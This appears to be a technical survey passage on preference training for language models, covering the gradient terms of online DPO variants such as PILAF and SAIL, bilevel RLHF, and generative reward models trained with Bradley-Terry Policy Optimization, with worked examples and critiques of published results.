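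Shi, Zhou and Du also interpret two common heuristics as rough versions of the tilted half of the mixture. Taking the best and worst of N responses tends to produce wide gaps, but the strength of the tilt depends on N and not on the size of the rewards. With N = 2, this is the same as on-policy sampling. With N = 8 and normally distributed scores, the average gap is about 2.5 times as wide as for two random responses. Pairing a response from the policy with one from the reference is equivalent to tilting in opposite directions from the normalised geometric mean of the two distributions, instead of from the current policy. The tilt is r_θ/(2β) instead of PILAF's r_θ, so it is five times as strong at β = 0.1.

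PILAF generates pairs in the right proportions. Another approach is to generate several responses and choose which to have labelled. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as the problem of finding, for a fixed number of labels, the distribution over candidate pairs that most improves the final policy.

Simple selection rules have done less well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks the prompts where the policy's responses are most uncertain, and then the pairs with the widest implicit gaps. It compared this rule with random on-policy pairs in online DPO, using four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges. The rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule did prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of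 the judges, random pairs cut its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with very large variation between runs, while the selection rule left accuracy unchanged.

The rule resembles PILAF in favouring wide predicted gaps, but it discards close pairs, so it isn't designed to match the policy gradient. The negative result therefore doesn't directly apply to PILAF. It does show that random on-policy pairs are a strong baseline. The rule made training steadier with little gain in win rate, which is similar to PILAF's lower KL divergence at nearly the same reward in the online runs.

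## When the reward parameters also change what is sampled

The preference gradients in the earlier sections are computed with the sampled pairs held fixed, which is correct when the dataset already exists. In online training, a policy that serves as its own reward model also generates the responses that labellers compare. Its parameters then affect both the scores and which pairs are sampled, and the effect on sampling adds a policy-gradient term to the gradient of the preference loss. A similar term appears in reward models that write out their reasoning before they score, but there it accounts for the parameters' effect on the sampled reasoning rather than on the sampled pairs.

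### The sampling term

Suppose the policy draws both responses to a prompt, and let ℓ_θ(a, b) be the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair, averaged over the labeller's possible choices. The expected loss is

L(θ) = Σ_(a,b) π_θ(a) π_θ(b) ℓ_θ(a, b).

All three factors depend on θ. The product rule, together with the log-derivative identity, gives

∇_θ L = E[∇_θ ℓ_θ(a, b)] + E[ℓ_θ(a, b) (∇_θ log π_θ(a) + ∇_θ log π_θ(b))].

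The average of ∇_θ ℓ_θ is the fixed-sample gradient. The rest of the gradient, the sampling term, accounts for how the sampled pairs change with θ. The labels add no third term because, given a and b, the probability that a labeller prefers a to b does not depend on θ.

The sampling term is a policy gradient in which the reward is minus the loss. Gradient descent therefore shifts sampling toward responses that appear in pairs with a low average loss.

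At the reference policy every pair has the same loss, log 2, so the sampling term averages to zero and does not change the expected first step. After that it can matter a great deal, because only the fixed-sample gradient of the DPO loss has a factor of β, so the sampling term is relatively large when β is small.

### The case for including it

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) consider the case where the reward model is separate from the policy. In repeated rounds of RLHF, the reward model determines the policy, and the policy generates the next clips or responses for people to compare. Chakraborty and colleagues say that earlier methods ignored this dependence, and so trained the reward model on an incorrect objective and produced misaligned policies. They write the problem as a bilevel optimisation, with one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem finds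 the best policy θ*(φ) for a reward model with parameters φ. The outer problem chooses φ to predict preferences on data from that policy.

The sampling term now needs ∇_φ log π_θ*(φ), which describes how the best policy would respond to a change in the reward model. At the best policy, the expected reward V has zero gradient with respect to θ. Differentiating that condition with respect to φ gives

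∇_φ log π = −(∇²_φθ V)(∇²_θ V)⁻¹ ∇_θ log π.

The matrix ∇²_θ V has one row and one column for every policy parameter. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can invert it directly.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested an approximate version on simulated robot tasks, including walking, opening a door and pressing a button. Simulated teachers labelled the clips using the true reward, with some deliberate mistakes. Over five random seeds, the method reached high reward sooner than PEBBLE, an earlier preference-based algorithm, and reduced the number of samples needed by up to 63 per cent. These comparisons are between whole algorithms, so they do not show how much the sampling term contributed. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the outer gradient shrinks towards zero, but not that the reward model approaches the true reward.

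Two later papers avoid the matrix inverse. In *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) train one policy on the reward alone and another on the reward plus a small multiple of the outer objective. They replace the term for the indirect effect of φ with the difference between the two policies' reward gradients, divided by that multiple. They prove convergence but report no experiments.

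Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, use the implicit reward, which makes the policy its own reward model. This removes the inner problem, and the sampling term needs only the ordinary score functions. The result is the two-part gradient above with the signs reversed, because they maximise the log-likelihood. Their formula for the sampling term prints the preferred response's score function twice, but the second should be the rejected response's. They argue that training without the sampling term suffers from distribution shift and gives biased alignment.

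The fixed-sample gradient is a biased estimate of ∇_θ L when the policy generates the pairs. Whether this bias is a defect depends on whether developers should minimise this L.

### How easier pairs lower the loss

A policy can lower this loss by predicting labels better or by generating pairs whose labels are easier to predict. The fixed-sample gradient accounts only for the first effect.

When the implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, the policy's predicted preferences are correct and the fixed-sample gradient is zero. The loss on each pair still equals the entropy of its label, which is highest when either response is equally likely to be preferred and falls towards zero as the preference becomes certain. The sampling term therefore continues to push the policy towards pairs with low entropy.

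The earlier prompt has two responses with true rewards of 2.0 and 1.0. The reference policy produces each half the time, and β = 0.1. The policy that maximises J produces the better response 99.995 per cent of the time, and its implicit reward gap is exactly 1, matching the true gap. But this policy nearly always draws the better response twice, and the label on two identical responses is random, which gives a loss of 0.693. A pair containing both responses has a lower loss, 0.582. The sampling term therefore pushes the policy to produce the worse response more often, so that more pairs contain both.

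The table gives the descent direction for the log-odds of the better response, in thousandths. Positive numbers make that response more likely.

| Chance of the better response | Fixed-sample part | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.55 | 0.00 | 11.55 |
| 73% | 8.10 | −3.97 | 4.13 |
| 81% | 5.94 | −5.94 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 3.17 | −6.44 | −3.27 |

Training with the full gradient stops at 81 per cent. The loss there is 0.684, lower than the 0.693 of the best policy, but J is 1.79 instead of 1.93. This contradicts the claim in *SAIL*'s introduction that the procedure converges to the ground truth. The minimum is in the wrong place even though the example has unlimited data, exact gradients and a policy able to represent the true reward. A larger β makes the error smaller. With β = 1, training with the full gradient stops at 69 per cent, and the best policy is at 73.

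Discarding pairs of identical responses would fix this example but not the general problem, because two different responses that are equally good are also each preferred half the time. Suppose a prompt has two good responses with a true reward of 4 and a bad one with a reward of 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. At the best policy, pairs of different responses that include a given good response have an average loss of 0.68, and those that include the bad one have an average loss of 0.09. The sampling term would make the bad response more common because the labels on its pairs are easier to predict.

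Ding and colleagues see the pressure towards contrasting pairs as an advantage because it encourages exploration. Variety can help early in training, but the sampling term does not distinguish a promising new response from an obviously bad one. A better argument for the term applies when the policy cannot represent the true reward. A high loss may then mean that the implicit reward is wrong about some responses, and producing them less often would be a sensible precaution. But the loss is also high when two responses are about equally good.

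If a reward model supplies the labels, developers know the label probabilities and can subtract the label entropy from each pair's loss. The remaining loss measures only prediction error, and the true reward becomes a minimum. But this correction can favor collapse, because a policy that always produces the same response also has no prediction error, even if that response is the worst available.

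Most online methods leave out the sampling term, as Gaur and colleagues note in their criticism of current practice. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, samples several responses from the model at each training step, then differentiates the loss on those samples. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* derives its gradient for a fixed pair distribution, then sets that distribution equal to the current policy's. PILAF also treats its sampler as fixed when it differentiates.

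Developers who want a high J should also leave out the sampling term by default. The fixed-sample gradient is zero at the true reward whenever the model can represent it, and the identities linking on-policy preference training to the policy gradient hold only without the sampling term. Including the term makes sense if the goal is to minimise prediction loss on the policy's own output rather than to produce good responses.

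### Experiments with SAIL

Ding and colleagues tested three versions of SAIL. Each starts from ordinary DPO on a stored dataset and replaces a fraction of the training pairs:

- DDP keeps the dataset's responses but sometimes relabels them using the policy's own predicted preferences.
- DPP generates new responses with the policy and lets the policy label them.
- DPR generates new responses with the policy and has a separate reward model label them.

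Only DPP and DPR include the sampling term. DDP and DPP add another term because the policy's parameters also affect the labels. If the policy supplied all the labels, the expected loss on a pair would be the entropy of its prediction σ(Δ), and the derivative with respect to the gap would be −Δσ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). Gradient descent would then widen every gap the policy already had, whether right or wrong. In DDP and DPP, the only outside information about preferences comes from the dataset's labels.

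The team first used Qwen1.5-0.5B and 10,000 preference records about helpfulness and harmlessness to search for good values of two settings, the fraction of replaced pairs and a coefficient on the added gradient terms. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against the dataset's preferred responses. The best win-rate improvements over DPO were 3.9 per cent for DDP, 11.6 per cent for DPP and 11.4 per cent for DPR. The three methods added 12, 86 and 189 per cent to the training time, respectively. DPP became unstable when the fraction exceeded 0.3 or the coefficient exceeded 0.4.

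The team then applied the chosen settings to Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion), using UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

| Method | Phi-3 win rate | Llama-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.3 | 34.0 | 8.26 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2 | 39.1 | 8.44 | 8.05 |
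| SAIL-DDP | 40.9 | 36.4 | 8.15 | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7 | 50.4 | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3 | 47.2 | 8.37 | 8.61 |

DPP and DPR clearly beat DPO on win rate, but unlike DPO, they also trained on fresh responses. There was no comparison run with the same fresh responses and labels and a coefficient of zero on the sampling term, so the gains may come entirely from the new data. The DDP results fit the algebra of self-labelling. DDP had the widest implicit reward gaps of any method on both models, yet a separate reward model scored its responses below DPO's.

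The demonstration code in the paper's appendix also departs from the derivation by dividing the sampling term by the response's log-probability. A log-probability is negative, so the division reverses the term's sign and makes high-loss responses more likely instead of less. It also shrinks the term, by a factor of 200 for a response with a log-probability of −200. If the experiments used this code, they did not test the gradient the paper derives.

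### Later work on the same objective

The sampling term still appears in theoretical papers. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that SAIL's objective is not guaranteed to be strongly concave. Strong concavity would ensure a single maximum, so they add a reverse-KL penalty to address this.

In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) study systematic errors in the labels by letting an adversary shift each preference probability by up to ρ. The loss on a pair is linear in that probability, with slope −Δ_θ, where Δ_θ is the implicit reward gap. The worst case therefore adds exactly ρ|Δ_θ| to the pair's loss, so the robust objective is SAIL's loss plus a penalty on large gaps. For policies whose logits are linear in fixed features, they prove that training approaches a stationary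 point, and setting ρ = 0 gives the same guarantee for plain SAIL. In the two-response example, the policy that produces the better response 81 per cent of the time is such a stationary point, so the guarantee does not rule out stopping there.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to ranked lists. With K responses, the sampling term becomes the loss on the whole list times the sum of the K score functions. The online experiments used Qwen3 models, with a frozen reward model to rank the responses and pairwise SAIL as the baseline. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reward model scored SAIL's response higher than the starting model's on 67.2 per cent of prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, SAIL had a win rate of 25.0 per cent against the dataset's preferred responses, compared with 24.6 per cent for the starting model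 and 28.9 per cent for the best robust version with four responses. The main comparisons vary the list size and the degree of robustness, but all of them use the SAIL-style objective, so they don't show whether the sampling term helps.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

A standard reward model computes a score in a single pass. A generative preference model writes an assessment of the response before giving a score, so it can check a calculation or identify an instruction the response missed. The assessment is sampled from the reward model itself, so the score depends on a random draw.

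A policy gradient is appropriate here even though the sampling term was questionable in online training. The preference pairs and their labels come from a fixed dataset, and changing φ changes only the reasoning. Training can't lower the loss by shifting to easier pairs, so any reduction from better reasoning comes from better predictions.

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, derive the gradient for such a model. After reading a response y, the model writes reasoning o. A further prompt asks whether the response is good, and the software reads off the probability of the answer "Yes" without generating any more text. The response's strength is this probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written:

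p(y) = E_o[π_φ(Yes | y, o)].

Writing p_w and p_l for the strengths of the preferred and rejected responses, the predicted chance of the observed choice is p_w/(p_w + p_l). This is the Bradley-Terry model with log p as the reward, so the gradient for one pair has the familiar form

−[p_l/(p_w + p_l)] (∇_φ log p_w − ∇_φ log p_l).

The fraction is the error weight. The term log p is now the logarithm of an average over reasoning that cannot be computed exactly. Averaging the loss over individual samples of reasoning would optimise a different quantity. The usual substitute replaces the logarithm of an average with the average logarithm, which gives a lower bound. This fails here because the log-likelihood is log p_w − log(p_w + p_l), and subtracting a lower bound on the second logarithm gives an upper bound on that term.

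Feng, He and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient directly. Since ∇ log p = ∇p/p, they need ∇p, and the log-derivative identity gives

∇_φ p = E_o[π_φ(Yes | y, o) (∇_φ log π_φ(Yes | y, o) + ∇_φ log π_φ(o | y))].

They sample n pieces of reasoning for each response, write p_i for the probability of "Yes" after the i-th, and estimate

∇_φ log p ≈ Σ_i ω_i (∇_φ log π_φ(Yes | y, o_i) + ∇_φ log π_φ(o_i | y)), where ω_i = p_i / Σ_j p_j.

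The gradient of log π_φ(Yes | y, o_i) trains the scoring, as in an ordinary reward model. The gradient of log π_φ(o_i | y) is a policy gradient that trains the reasoning. Reasoning that leads to a confident "Yes" becomes more likely for the preferred response and, because the sign is reversed, less likely for the rejected one.

Suppose the model writes two assessments of each response. The probabilities of "Yes" are 0.9 and 0.3 for the preferred response, and 0.5 and 0.3 for the rejected one. The estimated strengths are 0.6 and 0.4, so the error weight is 0.4. The preferred response's assessments have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the rejected response's have 0.625 and 0.375. (The paper's formula for estimating the error weight has the preferred response's probabilities in the numerator, which would give 0.6. This appears to be a misprint, since the derivation before it has the rejected response's.)

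### Consistent but not unbiased

The estimates of ∇p and p are both unbiased, but their ratio is not, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. As n grows, both estimates converge to their true values and so does their ratio, so the estimator is consistent.

The bias is easy to see in a model that writes either a good assessment, after which it says "Yes" with probability 0.9, or a poor one, after which it says "Yes" with probability 0.1. Each occurs half the time, and one parameter controls the log-odds of the good assessment. The true derivative of log p with respect to that parameter is 0.4. The average estimates are:

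| Samples of reasoning, n | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.39 |

With one sample, the weight is always 1 and the reasoning receives no useful signal. With four samples, the number Feng, He and colleagues use, the estimate is about a fifth too small in this example. The error weight adds further bias because it is a ratio estimated from the same samples.

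The implementation departs further from the derivation by training the reasoning with GRPO, using the weights ω_i as rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the relative sizes of the updates, and extra samples do not remove this distortion. The error weight also has to multiply the update after this division, because the division would otherwise cancel it.

### Results

Feng, He and colleagues trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of preference data: helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics. Each training set had 14,000 to 20,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for two of the four base models. In pairwise GRPO, the prompt contains both responses, and the model reasons about which is better and receives a reward when it picks the one the labeller preferred.

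| Base model | Training | Helpful and harmless | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| | Pairwise GRPO | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| | Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| | Ordinary loss, reasoning written beforehand | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
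| | New method without the error weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| | Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

(For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper's appendix gives the new method 60.1 on instructions and 87.6 on mathematics.)

The margin over pairwise GRPO is very large in mathematics, but it overstates the benefit of the new gradient. The models had no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and pairwise GRPO fails when the model doesn't state its verdict in a set format. The new method avoids this failure because it reads a probability directly. Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole margin, though. RM-R1, a published pairwise model from the same base that did have supervised training, scored only 62.7, 52.2 and 55.0, and further training on the new datasets hardly helped.

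The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the harder baseline to beat. The new method beat it on all three tasks with all four base models, by 0.9 to 9.1 points. With test sets of about 800 to 1,000 pairs, the smaller differences could easily be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain wins in all twelve comparisons. The Llama results also suggest that training the reasoning matters, because accuracy hardly changed when the untrained model wrote the reasoning beforehand and the ordinary loss trained only on the result.

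Removing the error weight lowered scores by 11.4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by 19.5 in mathematics, leaving the model well below one that did no reasoning. Without the weight, training in effect minimises log p_l − log p_w, which has no lower limit, so the model can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability of "Yes" towards zero. DPO without its error weight failed in a similar way.

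The extra accuracy takes more compute. Scoring a response can mean generating up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and training does this four times for each response in a pair. Feng, He and colleagues evaluated accuracy and did not use the scores to train a policy. Such training could be slow if the policy's responses all score highly. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if two responses both have a probability of "Yes" above 0.9, their rewards differ by at most 0.11. The reward variance would then be low, which Razin and colleagues found can slow the policy gradient even when the rankings are accurate.
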